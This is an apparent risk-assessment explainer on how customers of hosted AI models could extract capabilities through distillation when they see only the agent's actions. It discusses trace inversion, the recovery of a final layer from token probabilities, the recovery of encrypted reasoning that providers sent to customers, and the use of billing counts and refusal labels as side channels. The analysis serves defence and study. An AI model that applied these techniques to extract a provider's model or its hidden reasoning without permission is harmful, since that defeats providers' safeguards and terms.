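# Model extraction risk when a model runs on the provider's hardware and shows only its actions to the customer

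## What a remotely run model keeps back and what its customer receives

Model extraction means using access to a model to build another that reproduces its parameters or abilities, without ever receiving the original's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their strongest models on machines they control and sell access to them over the internet. Customers send requests and receive the results. A growing part of this work is agentic, meaning that the model runs commands, edits files and operates software over many steps. The provider normally hides the reasoning the model writes before it acts, but the customer sees the actions and the finished work, and can keep a record of both, train on that record or sell it. How much of the model's ability a competitor could recover this way depends on what the record contains and how much another model can learn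 from training on it.

### Weights, tokens and training

A language model consists of its weights and a comparatively short program that applies them to text. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each next token, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the software picks one entry, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The provider can send the customer only the chosen tokens and keep the probabilities and weights on its own machines.

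Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model at once, but a customer of a remotely run model can copy it only by training another model on examples of its work. This requires a model to start from, a large collection of examples, computers to train on, and tests to measure how much the copy has learned. The result is usually an approximation, but the copyist does not have to break into anything. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that American developers have invested heavily in protecting weights from insiders and hackers, and that training on a model's responses bypasses those protections entirely.

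Such training is usually called distillation. One model, the student, trains on the outputs or judgements of another, the teacher. The student has normally already been through pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across much of the public internet. The teacher's material usually comes in afterwards, though it can also be used in pre-training. Two kinds of training after pre-training matter most.

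In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the student receives a request x and an example response made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term is small when the student gives a high probability to the next token in the example. The formula does not account for whether the response is correct or how the teacher arrived at it. If the teacher worked for an hour in private and then wrote one line, the student trains only on that line.

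Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't require examples to imitate. The student makes its own attempts at a task, a grader (a model or a program) scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. A teacher can still serve as the grader. According to CNAS, checking that 1 + 2 = 3 takes little capability, while judging whether someone has converted an entire codebase to another programming language with every feature intact takes a great deal.

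### Forms of access, from most to least revealing

Providers can sell the same model's work in forms that expose very different amounts of it.

| Form of access | What the customer can record | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | The whole model | Training data and methods, if it chooses |
| Token probabilities | The text, with the probabilities of likely alternatives at each step | The weights |
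| Full reasoning text | Everything the model writes, including its working | The weights and probabilities |
| Answers with a reasoning summary | The answer and a short account of the working | The working itself |
| Visible action record | Each command, click, edit and message, and what came back | Any account of the working |
| Finished work alone | The delivered report, program or file | The steps that led to it |

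Hidden reasoning, which developers also call the chain of thought, is the text a model writes for itself before acting or answering, which the provider does not show the customer. A trajectory is the record of what the agent saw and did at each step of one task. Actions-only access covers the last two rows of the table, where the customer gets no reasoning, token probabilities or weights.

The ranking is only a rule of thumb. Token probabilities for a one-word answer may be less useful for training a student model than ten pages of reasoning, and a record of several hundred commands can easily contain more information than a one-paragraph summary.

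Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show customers at most a summary of the reasoning of the leading models they host. Anthropic states in *Thinking*, its current guide for developers, that no setting returns the raw reasoning. Customers may request a summary, which a separate model writes, but recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, send no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its reasoning models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. It supplies summaries only to customers who opt in, and may ask them to verify their organisation first. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, models up to Gemini 3.5 return only the final output unless the customer turns summaries on.

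In older documentation, Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, listed token probabilities as unsupported for OpenAI's earlier o-series reasoning models.

In an example from Anthropic's guide, a developer reports that a login test fails after an hour and asks the model to find and fix the cause. Under the default setting, the developer's software receives, partway through the job, a block of reasoning with no text, a second blank block, and an instruction to edit a file called auth.py. Under a different setting, the second block contains a short progress note that the code that retries a login never refreshes the expired token and that the model is about to add that step. The edit is visible under either setting because the developer's software has to carry it out. Strict actions-only access therefore reveals slightly less than the standard service of any of the three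 companies, whose customers can generally request a summary.

All three also send the customer an encrypted copy of the reasoning. The customer's software can't read this block, but it stores it and returns it with the next request, because a model partway through a long task can't continue without its earlier reasoning. OpenAI discards such blocks when a conversation moves to another model family, a less capable model, or another organisation or user, and calls this "one of our safeguards against distillation".

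Some other models are available with more revealing forms of access. OpenAI publishes gpt-oss with downloadable weights, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the model's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not offer for its hosted models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on similar terms. An imitator can therefore start from a free model with visible reasoning, even when the teacher model's reasoning is hidden.

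Recipients who see only finished work, the case at the other end of the table, are usually further down the chain of sale than the provider's direct customers. For example, a client of a consultancy that uses Claude may get only a report. But someone who buys the consultancy's logs could get every trajectory, so the provider's exposure depends partly on what its customers keep.

### Three things an imitator may want

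Let f stand for the provider's model and g for the imitator's.

The most ambitious aim is to recover f's weights, or another set of parameters that computes exactly the same function. A looser aim is for g(x) to equal f(x) for nearly every request x, including the ones f gets wrong, though the weights may differ. The third aim is to match f's ability in one field, such as software engineering. For this, g only has to score about as well as f on that field's tasks, even if it solves them differently.

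Two coding models that each fix 80 out of 100 software faults might have as few as 60 fixed faults in common, and might write different code for every one of those. The second model would be a poor replica of the first but would compete equally well as a product, because customers pay for fixed faults and few of them care whether the fix is the one Claude would have written. The third aim therefore matters most commercially. A rival business does not need a close replica, though one has other uses, such as studying the original's weaknesses offline.

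*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) assumes an attacker who sees a model's answers, and perhaps summaries of its reasoning, and wants to improve the reasoning of their own model. The attacker writes artificial reasoning to fit the visible answers and trains a student model on it. The attack succeeds if the student improves, whether or not the artificial reasoning matches the original model's hidden reasoning.

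CNAS notes that an imitator can also target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the benefits are very uneven. A laboratory that lacks a full training process for some skill can gain a great deal, quickly, from the leading model's output in that area. But he also warns that training on a given teacher model's outputs has sometimes made the student model worse, for reasons that researchers did not foresee. An imitator still has to do research to make use of a large stock of another model's output, and the size of that stock is only a crude guide to what the student will gain.

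### From distillation to hidden reasoning

Distillation began as a way for developers to shrink models of their own. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean set out the standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). An image classifier gives a score zᵢ to each possible label i and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The developer chooses the temperature, T. A higher T evens out the probabilities, so unlikely labels count for more in training. The student learns to reproduce all the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives a photograph a 90% probability of being a husky, 9% of being a wolf and almost none of being a teapot, the student learns something about how huskies resemble wolves, which it would not learn from the label "husky" alone.

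A year later Florian Tramèr and colleagues turned the same kind of information against a model's owner. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) they examined commercial services that returned a prediction along with a confidence score. For a simple model called logistic regression, the confidence p on an input x satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

where w and b are the secret parameters. With d input features there are d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 well-chosen queries give enough equations to solve for all of them. Withholding the confidence scores was the obvious remedy, and the researchers found that it still left room for harmful extraction. The algebra itself does not carry over to a modern language model seen only through its text. Such a model has billions of weights in many non-linear layers, and the customer lacks the exact probabilities with which to write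 the equations down.

As later work moved from classifiers to language models, "distillation" came to mean, usually, training on text written by a stronger model. Lambert, in Interconnects, prefers to call this synthetic data, and points out that the 2015 technique is impossible through the providers' interfaces because they do not expose the information it requires. He also considers synthetic data arguably the most useful everyday method AI researchers have for improving models.

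Distillation is in itself an ordinary and lawful technique. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post accusing three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts, calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that frontier laboratories routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. CNAS adds that OpenAI sells customers tools for it. The disputes are about permission, since providers' terms of service have long barred customers from using outputs to build competing models, though Lambert recalls no action against any of the smaller developers who did so. CNAS reserves "adversarial distillation" for unauthorised extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary or a developer under its jurisdiction. That is narrower than model extraction, which a domestic rival could also carry out with the same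 commercial effect.

Providers began to hide reasoning in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives several reasons for the decision. The company wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of, for example, manipulation of the user. This required leaving the reasoning unaltered, with no training to make it polite or compliant, and OpenAI did not want to show users such raw text. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. To partly compensate for hiding the reasoning, OpenAI taught the model to repeat any useful ideas from it in the answer. This matters to an assessor because customers can record the answers, and with them part of the reasoning's content.

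Anthropic showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, as a research preview. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) gives trust, alignment research and plain interest as reasons. The drawbacks it lists do not include distillation, but they do include the risks that attackers might use the text to find better ways past the model's safeguards and that a model might hide some of its thoughts if it learned they were on display. With Claude 4, the next generation, Anthropic switched to summaries, according to its *Extended thinking*. Google also showed its Gemini models' reasoning for a time and then withdrew it. Lambert thinks fear of distillation was the likely cause, though this is his inference, not Google's explanation.

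The stated reasons have varied since then. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written around the time of its o3 and o4-mini models, gives safety as the reason for using summaries. Anthropic now refers to "preventing misuse" without specifying which kind. Because the motives are mixed, a provider's choice to hide reasoning is weak evidence that it believes this will stop a determined imitator. Both companies now actively guard the reasoning, though. For example, OpenAI discards encrypted blocks, and Anthropic's newer models may refuse a request that tries to draw the hidden reasoning into the visible answer, under a refusal category named "reasoning_extraction".

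## Listing everything the customer can record

An assessment of extraction risk starts with a list of everything that reaches the customer. The list is fairly long even when the provider shows only the model's actions, because the software that runs an agent also logs bills, delays and error codes, which carry some information about the hidden reasoning.

In an invented example, a company asks a hosted coding agent to fix a rounding fault in its billing program. The agent takes 40 steps, mostly searches, file reads, edits and test runs, and delivers a patch, which is a file listing the lines to remove and add. It writes 30,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and 4,000 tokens that the company can see, 600 of which are the patch.

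| Channel | What the customer can record | What a learner can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | The request, standing instructions and attached files | The input half of a training example |
| Observations | What each command returned, such as file contents or test results | The situation in which the model chose its next action |
| Commands and edits | Each action, word for word | The choices, including the dead ends |
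| Messages | Progress notes, questions, the closing explanation | Some of the reasons for the choices |
| Finished work | The patch, report or file | A result to aim for, which tests can often score |
| Reasoning summary | A short account of the working, if the provider offers one | An outline of the working |
| Billed token count | The length of everything the model wrote, hidden text included | How much hidden work each step took |
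| Timing | The delay before each reply | A rougher version of the same thing |
| Refusals and errors | A label for why the model stopped | Where safeguards and length limits lie |

### What one task puts in the log

The customer writes the task text, and its own machines produce the observations, so the provider can't withhold either. The observations are often longer than everything the model writes. One source file of 500 lines may come to 5,000 tokens, which is more than all the agent's visible output in the billing task. A student model needs the observations as context, though it doesn't need to learn to produce them. For example, it would learn very little from a command to change line 212 if it couldn't see that line.

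The log records the commands and edits exactly. In the billing task, it might show that the agent searched for the rounding function, opened two files, changed one line, ran the tests, saw a failure, undid the change and repaired the other file. An experienced programmer could probably guess from the failed test why the agent gave up on the first file. The log would not show any repairs that the agent considered and rejected without trying them.

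Messages fill some of these gaps. For example, several recent Claude models can write progress notes before a command. According to Anthropic, a customer who turns these notes on normally receives a sentence or two summarised from a longer text, and the models write fewer notes at higher effort settings and in long chains of commands. Claude's explanations are therefore less frequent in long and difficult tasks, where they would be most useful to a learner. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* also describes a label that distinguishes remarks the model makes between commands from its final answer. Code comments and the names of new tests explain the model's choices too, and the provider can't easily remove them because they are part of the product.

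### Repeated runs

Because the customer chooses the task and usually owns the environment, it can restore the billing program to its original state and run the same job again. If it runs the job 20 times and the agent's patch passes the customer's tests in 14 of them, the customer has 14 successes and 6 failures from the same starting point, labelled by its own tests rather than by the provider.

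The company can also compare the runs step by step. If the agent opens the same file first in 18 of the 20 runs, it probably does so about 90% of the time, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The company has then estimated a probability that the provider never disclosed, though only for a whole action at one point in one task.

Customers can also compare a model's results across settings. OpenAI lets them choose how much effort a model puts into its reasoning, with up to six levels depending on the model, and they can run the same task at several levels. *PotARCin* (2026), an evaluation of how well models pick up abstract rules, found that Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved 21.8% of a set of puzzles with thinking off and 37.6% with it on. This comparison measured how much the reasoning contributed to the result without the researchers needing to read it. Anthropic has since removed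 the option to turn thinking off from its strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but customers can still lower the effort.

Someone who only buys the company's logs can do none of this. A buyer typically gets one run of each task, on problems someone else chose, and can tell whether the work was good only if the company saved the test results. The inventory therefore needs a separate entry for each kind of recipient.

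### How much of the work is visible

The visible share of what the agent wrote in the billing task is

4,000 / (30,000 + 4,000) ≈ 12%

Each step averages 750 hidden tokens and 100 visible ones. If the company passes on only the patch, the recipient gets 600 of the 34,000 tokens, or just under 2%. The patch gives the recipient a correct answer without the searches, the order of the work or the failed first repair. The company pays for all 34,000 tokens either way.

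The visible share of output tokens varies a great deal. OpenAI's guide prints a sample bill with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning, so 14% are visible. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a higher share for an OpenAI model that assessed 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Depending on the prompt, the model averaged 1,700 to 3,500 hidden tokens and 1,000 to 1,300 visible ones, so the visible share was between a fifth and a little over two-fifths. Written legal assessments are long, and the share would be much lower for a one-line answer to a hard mathematical problem. An assessor with access to a customer's bills should calculate the share from those rather than rely on a typical figure.

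The percentages also measure only volume. A learner may well gain more from the 600 tokens of the patch than from any other 600 in the record, so "12% visible" does not mean that 12% of the ability is exposed.

A customer who can request reasoning summaries can record considerably more text. Zhang and colleagues collected summaries from GPT-5.4 mini on problems in mathematics, science, programming and logic. The median summary was about 592 tokens long, and the hidden reasoning was about 4.2 times as long as the summaries, which implies around 2,500 hidden tokens for a typical problem. At that ratio, the 30,000 hidden tokens of the billing task would be summarized in about 7,100 tokens, and the company would have about 11,000 tokens of the model's writing instead of 4,000. The ratio comes from self-contained problems, so it may not hold for an agent that reasons in short bursts between commands.

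Length is also a poor guide to what a summary preserves. Anthropic's documentation says its summaries keep the key ideas of the reasoning, and many probably do. But *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries with the hidden reasoning and found a considerable number of unfaithful ones. On one competition problem, Claude Opus 4.8 began its hidden reasoning by recalling the answer before checking it, but the summary began as though the model were working the problem out from the start. In another case, the model half-remembered a value, doubted it and dropped it, but the summary stated it without qualification. A summary from GPT-5.6 Sol contained no mathematics, although the reasoning was mostly dense case-by-case counting. These are selected examples and don't give an error rate. Still, a learner that trained on such summaries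 as if they were shortened transcripts would be training partly on things the model never did.

In the study of the human rights cases, the summary was empty in 50%, 20% or 7% of cases, depending on which of three prompts the researchers used, even though each call had used thousands of reasoning tokens. Zhang and colleagues calculated their median of 592 tokens from non-empty summaries only, so multiplying it by the number of requests will overestimate what a customer of GPT-5.4 mini could collect.

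### Token counts, delays and refusals

Providers charge the same rate for hidden reasoning as for visible output, and customers expect to be able to check their bills. OpenAI therefore reports the exact number of reasoning tokens with each response. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning even when it returns none of the text. A customer can generally calculate the length of the hidden reasoning by subtracting the visible tokens from the total, which is how Zhang and colleagues calculated their compression figure.

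In agentic work the token counts are quite fine-grained, because the customer's software makes a new request after every command. The billing task produces about 40 counts. If 9,000 of the 30,000 hidden tokens came just before the agent abandoned the first file, the company would know that this decision was the hard one, but not how the agent made it.

How well a thinking-token count indicates a task's difficulty depends on the model. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive visual puzzles and compared the hardest quarter of the tasks with the easiest quarter. GPT-6 Astra used 2.3 times as many thinking tokens on the hard ones, Claude Fable 5.1 used 2.0 times as many and Gemini 4 Argon 1.9 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max used at most 1.07 times as many. The models with higher ratios also tended to solve more puzzles (a correlation of 0.82). At least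 on these puzzles, then, the models most worth copying tend to be the ones whose billed token counts best distinguish hard tasks from easy ones. A learner could use those counts to decide which tasks to study further.

A count between 0 and 30,000 still carries little information. It holds at most 15 bits, less than a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 (about 17 bits). A learner can use the count to choose or weight examples, or to check that artificial reasoning has a plausible length, but it contains none of the reasoning's content.

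Timing provides similar information to the token count, but less precisely. *PotARCin* reports that when testing moved from one set of puzzles to a more demanding one, Claude Opus 4.6 used clearly more thinking tokens, its delays grew even more sharply, and the evaluation took about three times as long. Delays also depend on how busy the provider's machines are, so a customer with an exact token count has little reason to measure them. Timing is mainly useful to people who never see the bill, such as users of a product built on the model.

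Anthropic also labels each response with the reason it ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven possible values, including those for when the model finished, called a tool, reached the customer's length limit, filled its context window (the amount of text it can work with at once) or declined the request. If the model declined, a second label may give the category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* names cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to draw the hidden reasoning into the answer. Honest developers need these labels because harmless work in security, biology or machine learning can also trigger a refusal. An imitator can use the same labels to see which safeguard stopped a request. But a refusal is of almost no use for training another model to copy the original's skill, because it contains no solution.

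OpenAI warns that a model can reach its length limit while still reasoning and return nothing visible, though the customer still pays. The customer then learns nothing about the task except that it needs more reasoning than the limit allows.

### Text, token probabilities and weights

Nothing on the inventory contains the model's weights, and recovering a large model's weights from text is hopeless. At roughly 17 bits per token, the 4,000 visible tokens of the billing task carry at most about 66,000 bits. Providers do not publish the size of their leading models, but a model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each would hold 16 trillion bits. Collecting that much information would take about 240 million such tasks even if every token carried the maximum, and ordinary code and prose carry much less because they are far more predictable.

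The customer would then still have to turn the text into weights, and there is no known way to do that. Researchers have reconstructed some small neural networks almost exactly from their outputs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) explains why those methods fail on commercial language models. The methods change an input very slightly and measure how the output changes, which makes little sense when the inputs are whole tokens. They also can't handle components such as attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. Commercial models are also orders of magnitude larger than those networks, and their interfaces return numbers to limited precision.

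Carlini and colleagues did recover one layer of some commercial models, but they needed token probabilities to do it. In its last step, a language model takes h internal numbers, which it has computed from the prompt p, and multiplies them by a matrix W to get a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

scores = W · g(p)

Here g(p) stands for the h internal numbers, so every list of l scores is a mixture of the same h columns of W. In models of that period, h was typically a few thousand and l was tens of thousands or more. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, every list of five scores after the first two could normally be built by adding multiples of those two. With a real model, someone who collects the scores for many random prompts finds that after about h lists, the new ones are all combinations of the old. Counting the lists needed to reach that point gives h, the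 width of the model, which usually goes with its overall size. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the method gave 2,047. The same lists also yield W, apart from an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

At the time, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Together, these features were enough to reconstruct the full lists of scores. The researchers spent under $20 to extract the whole final matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, confirming widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that extracting its matrix would cost under $2,000 in queries.

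These were the first precise parameters taken from a commercial language model through its interface, but they were a small part of each model. In LLaMA 65B, an open model on which the researchers tested their method, the final matrix has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, or about 262 million. That is 0.4% of the model's 65 billion weights, and it can't do anything useful without the rest. After the researchers disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive. An assessor can now treat the result as history, except that any token probabilities a service still returns belong near the top of the inventory.

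Repeated runs are a poor substitute for the missing probabilities. Twenty runs were enough to estimate roughly how often the agent opened a certain file first, but estimating a 50% probability to within a hundredth of a percentage point takes about 25 million. Anthropic's recent models also draw each token only from the most likely candidates that together hold 99% of the probability. Customers can't change this setting, so at any given point most of the vocabulary will never appear, however many times they run the model. The model also produces new hidden reasoning on every run, so the visible answers average over many different hidden texts, and the simple equation above no longer describes what the customer sees. An assessor can therefore set the risk of weight extraction from actions-only access close to zero and concentrate on whether a student model could learn the same abilities.

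### Reasoning sent out in encrypted form

The inventory also has to include the encrypted copy of the reasoning that travels back and forth during a long task, which the customer holds but can't read. In 2026, Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given customers in encrypted form. After they disclosed the flaw to the companies, they could no longer repeat the result.

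Anthropic's customer notice *Preserved thinking* explains that recent Claude models now check that encrypted reasoning comes back with the conversation that produced it. On some models, including Claude Fable 5.2, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it. Anthropic began the conversation check with new accounts, where it sees the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse, and applies it to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Some honest customers have to rework their software as a result, chiefly those whose programs shorten or rewrite earlier parts of a conversation to save space.

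Repairing the live service doesn't affect copies of encrypted reasoning that customers already hold. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 agent records that developers had posted on public websites with the encrypted reasoning still in them. A company that sells its logs may also pass on the encrypted blocks. The provider can't delete these copies, but it can retire the old keys so that its models no longer accept blocks made with them. This also breaks any paused work that honest customers hoped to resume.

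Panfilov and colleagues suggest instead keeping the reasoning on the provider's servers and giving the customer only a random identifier, which the provider uses to retrieve the reasoning when the next request arrives. The provider then needs more storage and a more complicated interface. OpenAI already offers something close to this, letting customers continue a conversation by citing the previous response's identifier. It sends encrypted reasoning to customers who don't want it to store their data, including organisations with a zero-retention agreement. These organisations often have good reasons for the agreement, and a provider that stopped sending encrypted reasoning would have to persuade them to accept some storage or do without reasoning that carries over between requests.

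Keeping reasoning on the server gives the customer no copy of the reasoning to store, publish or sell, and any later fix covers all of it at once. Some risk remains, because a model that can still see its earlier reasoning might repeat part of it in an answer. An assessor should still rate a service that sends out locked reasoning as more exposed than one that keeps reasoning on the server, even if both show customers exactly the same actions.

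## Working out what hidden reasoning withholds from a learner

Suppose the provider closes every gap, so that the customer's record holds situations and actions but no reasoning text in any form. One line of probability then describes what a student can learn from it:

p(a | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(a | x, z)

The situation x is all the information available to the agent that the customer can also see. In the billing task, that means the request, the files the agent has read and the results of its earlier commands. The hidden reasoning is z, and the action is a. p(z | x) is the probability that the teacher writes reasoning z in situation x, and p(a | x, z) is the probability that it then takes action a. The sum covers every reasoning text the teacher might have written.

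Suppose the agent suspects the rounding function 70% of the time and the tax table the other 30%. It opens a certain file 90% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, so its overall probability of opening the file is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A customer who reruns this step often enough can estimate the 0.69, but no number of reruns will reveal the other figures, because many combinations give the same total. A student model that opens the file 69% of the time without considering either cause fits the record just as well. It will probably do worse than the agent on the next company's code, where the evidence may point to the tax table.

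The student still has to get from x to a. It can try to do all the work inside its layers before it writes the first visible token, but that is often too little computation for a hard step. It can instead write its own reasoning, but then it needs a workable z, which the record doesn't supply. Supervised fine-tuning can't sum over every possible z, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10³⁷⁵⁰ texts of 750 tokens, the average length of the hidden reasoning per step in the billing task. An imitator has to guess plausible texts (trace inversion) or let the student search for useful ones by reinforcement learning.

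### Missing information and missing computation

Hiding z can hinder a learner in two ways. It can withhold information, so the learner needs more examples to eliminate the wrong rules. It can also make the computation harder, so that the examples identify the right rule but finding it takes too long. For instance, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them on an ordinary computer. The distinction matters for defence because a provider can limit how many examples a customer collects, but not how long the customer's computers work on them.

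A puzzle about parity (whether a count is odd or even) separates the two effects. Someone secretly picks 4 of 8 positions. For any string of 8 bits, the answer is 1 if the secret positions hold an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. If the secret positions are 2, 3, 5 and 8 and the string is 11011010, those positions hold 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the answer is 0.

Now suppose the learner also sees the running total after each secret bit, again as odd or even: 1, 1, 0, 0. The first total always equals the bit in position 2, so the learner only has to find the position that matches it every time. On random strings each example rules out about half of the wrong positions. Whether the total changes at the next step reveals the second secret bit in the same way, and so on. The whole job takes at most 4 × 8 = 32 comparisons between a position and a total. A learner that sees only the final 0 and tries every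 possibility has 70 sets of four positions to consider. That is still easy, but it soon gets out of hand if half the positions are always secret:

| Bits in the string | Possible secret sets | Comparisons if the learner sees running totals |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 | 32 |
| 32 | about 601 million | 512 |
| 256 | about 6 × 10⁷⁵ | 32,768 |

Hiding the running totals withholds little information compared with how much searching it adds. With 32 bits, a random example rules out any given wrong set half the time, so after 40 examples the expected number of wrong sets remaining is about 0.0005. With running totals, 20 examples would give the same assurance. Hiding the totals therefore doubles the data the learner needs, but increases the number of candidates to search from hundreds to hundreds of millions.

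Neural networks are particularly bad at this search. They are usually trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in whatever direction slightly improves the predictions. With parity, there is almost no signal about which direction that is, because a guess with 15 of the 16 secret positions right is correct on exactly half of random strings, the same as a coin toss.

Algebra solves the puzzle, though. Let sⱼ be 1 if position j is secret and 0 if not. Each example then gives an equation, s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … = y, in which all that matters is whether the sum is odd or even. With three bits, the examples 100 → 1, 110 → 1 and 011 → 1 give s₁ = 1, then s₂ = 0, then s₃ = 1. A laptop can solve the 32-bit version almost instantly by the same elimination, given slightly more than 32 random examples. The method needs error-free answers, because wrong ones make the equations contradict one another.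 Cryptographers base some schemes on the difficulty of this noisy version. So the puzzle's difficulty depends on the learner, even when the data is the same.

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) tested the puzzle on a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The model was the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018. The intermediate steps were parities of pairs of secret bits, then of pairs of pairs, up to the final answer. Without these steps, the researchers had to extend training from 100,000 updates to 300,000 for 16 bits and to 2 million for 18 bits. At 32 bits, the model had learned nothing after more than 2 million updates. With the steps, it learned the 32-bit task easily.

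They also proved, more generally, that a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time, can learn any function computable in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The training data must spell out the calculation in small steps, each depending on only a few earlier results. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some of these functions are impossible for any polynomial-time method to learn from the answers alone.

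The proof assumes that the learner sees every small step, correctly labelled and in a fixed order, which is far more than most written reasoning provides. For parity, the negative result covers only full gradient descent, which uses all the data in each update. Wies and colleagues note that other researchers have learned parities efficiently by updating on small samples from a specially prepared starting point. They also leave open whether seeing a few steps would help as much as seeing all of them.

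### What longer chains of reasoning cost the learner

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a teacher that is more like a language model. The teacher applies a fixed rule T times, each time adding one token based on the text so far, and the last token is the answer. One learner sees all T tokens and another sees only the last. Both are judged only on how well they predict the last token for new inputs.

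If the rule comes from a finite list F, the number of examples that suffices for either learner is

(2/ε) · (log |F| + log(1/δ))

where ε is the error rate the learner will accept and δ is the chance of missing that target. With a million candidate rules, an error rate of 5% and 99% confidence, this comes to about 740 examples. T does not appear in the formula. A teacher that reasons for 10,000 tokens needs no more examples than one that reasons for ten, even if all of the reasoning is hidden.

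For infinite families of rules, Joshi and colleagues use the VC dimension, D, which is the largest number of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The learner that sees only answers needs a number of examples that grows at most in proportion to D × T, and they construct families that need this many. For the learner that sees the steps, they proved a bound that grows with D × log T.

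Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, have since removed T from the bound for visible steps. They show that when the steps are hidden, the number of examples needed can grow at almost any rate between none and proportional to T, depending on the family. They also prove that no single measure of the kind learning theorists normally use can predict for which families the growth will be slower than proportional. So if a teacher's hidden reasoning becomes ten times longer, an imitator might need anywhere from no more examples than before to ten times as many, and an assessor can't determine from the theory where Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra falls in that range.

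Joshi and colleagues' computational result is stronger. It concerns a rule that writes 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. When the steps are visible, a learner can quickly find suitable weights by linear programming. When the steps are hidden, a number of examples that grows only with d² is still enough to identify a good rule, however long the chain. But no polynomial-time algorithm can find a rule that does reliably better than guessing, under an assumption that follows from, among other things, the security of RSA encryption. Under the same assumption, this problem has no algebraic shortcut, unlike the parity puzzle.

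These theorems assume a teacher that always gives the same output for the same input, a student whose family of rules includes the teacher's exact rule, and a single correct answer. Hosted models don't reliably meet any of these conditions. The hardness result also concerns the worst case in a family, so it shows that some hidden chains are infeasible to learn from their answers, but not that a coding agent's chains are among them.

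### The value of one visible chain

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how much more a learner gets from an example with its steps than from one without. They consider every candidate rule h that gives wrong answers on more than a fraction ε of inputs, and ask how often it would nevertheless match the teacher in both steps and answer:

I(ε) = the smallest value, over all such h, of −log P(h matches the teacher's steps and answer)

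The learner then needs about (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε) examples, where H is the list of candidates. Without the steps, ε replaces I(ε). Seeing the steps helps because it lets the learner rule out candidates that nearly always reach the right answer through the wrong steps. Suppose every candidate that gives wrong answers more than 1% of the time also takes wrong steps at least half the time. Then I(ε) is at least −log 0.5, or about 0.69. With a million candidates and 99% confidence, the learner needs 27 examples with steps or roughly 1,840 without.

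The researchers tested the formula on two small problems. In one, the teacher was a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as it reads symbols, and the steps were the states it visited. For inputs of 10 symbols, the theory predicted that one example with steps would be worth about 600 without them, and simulations found factors between 100 and 1,000. The other problem was a version of the threshold rule with 16 steps, where the theory predicted a factor of 6 and the simulation found about 5. Because the factors differ so much between these two toy problems, neither is a sensible default for a real model.

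As the learner was shown more of the automaton's path, starting from the beginning, the value of the record rose quickly and then levelled off. A provider that leaves part of the working visible may therefore reveal a larger share of its value than the visible share of tokens suggests. The comparison is imperfect because an agent's actions are scattered through the working rather than grouped at the start, and because an automaton's states are unusually informative.

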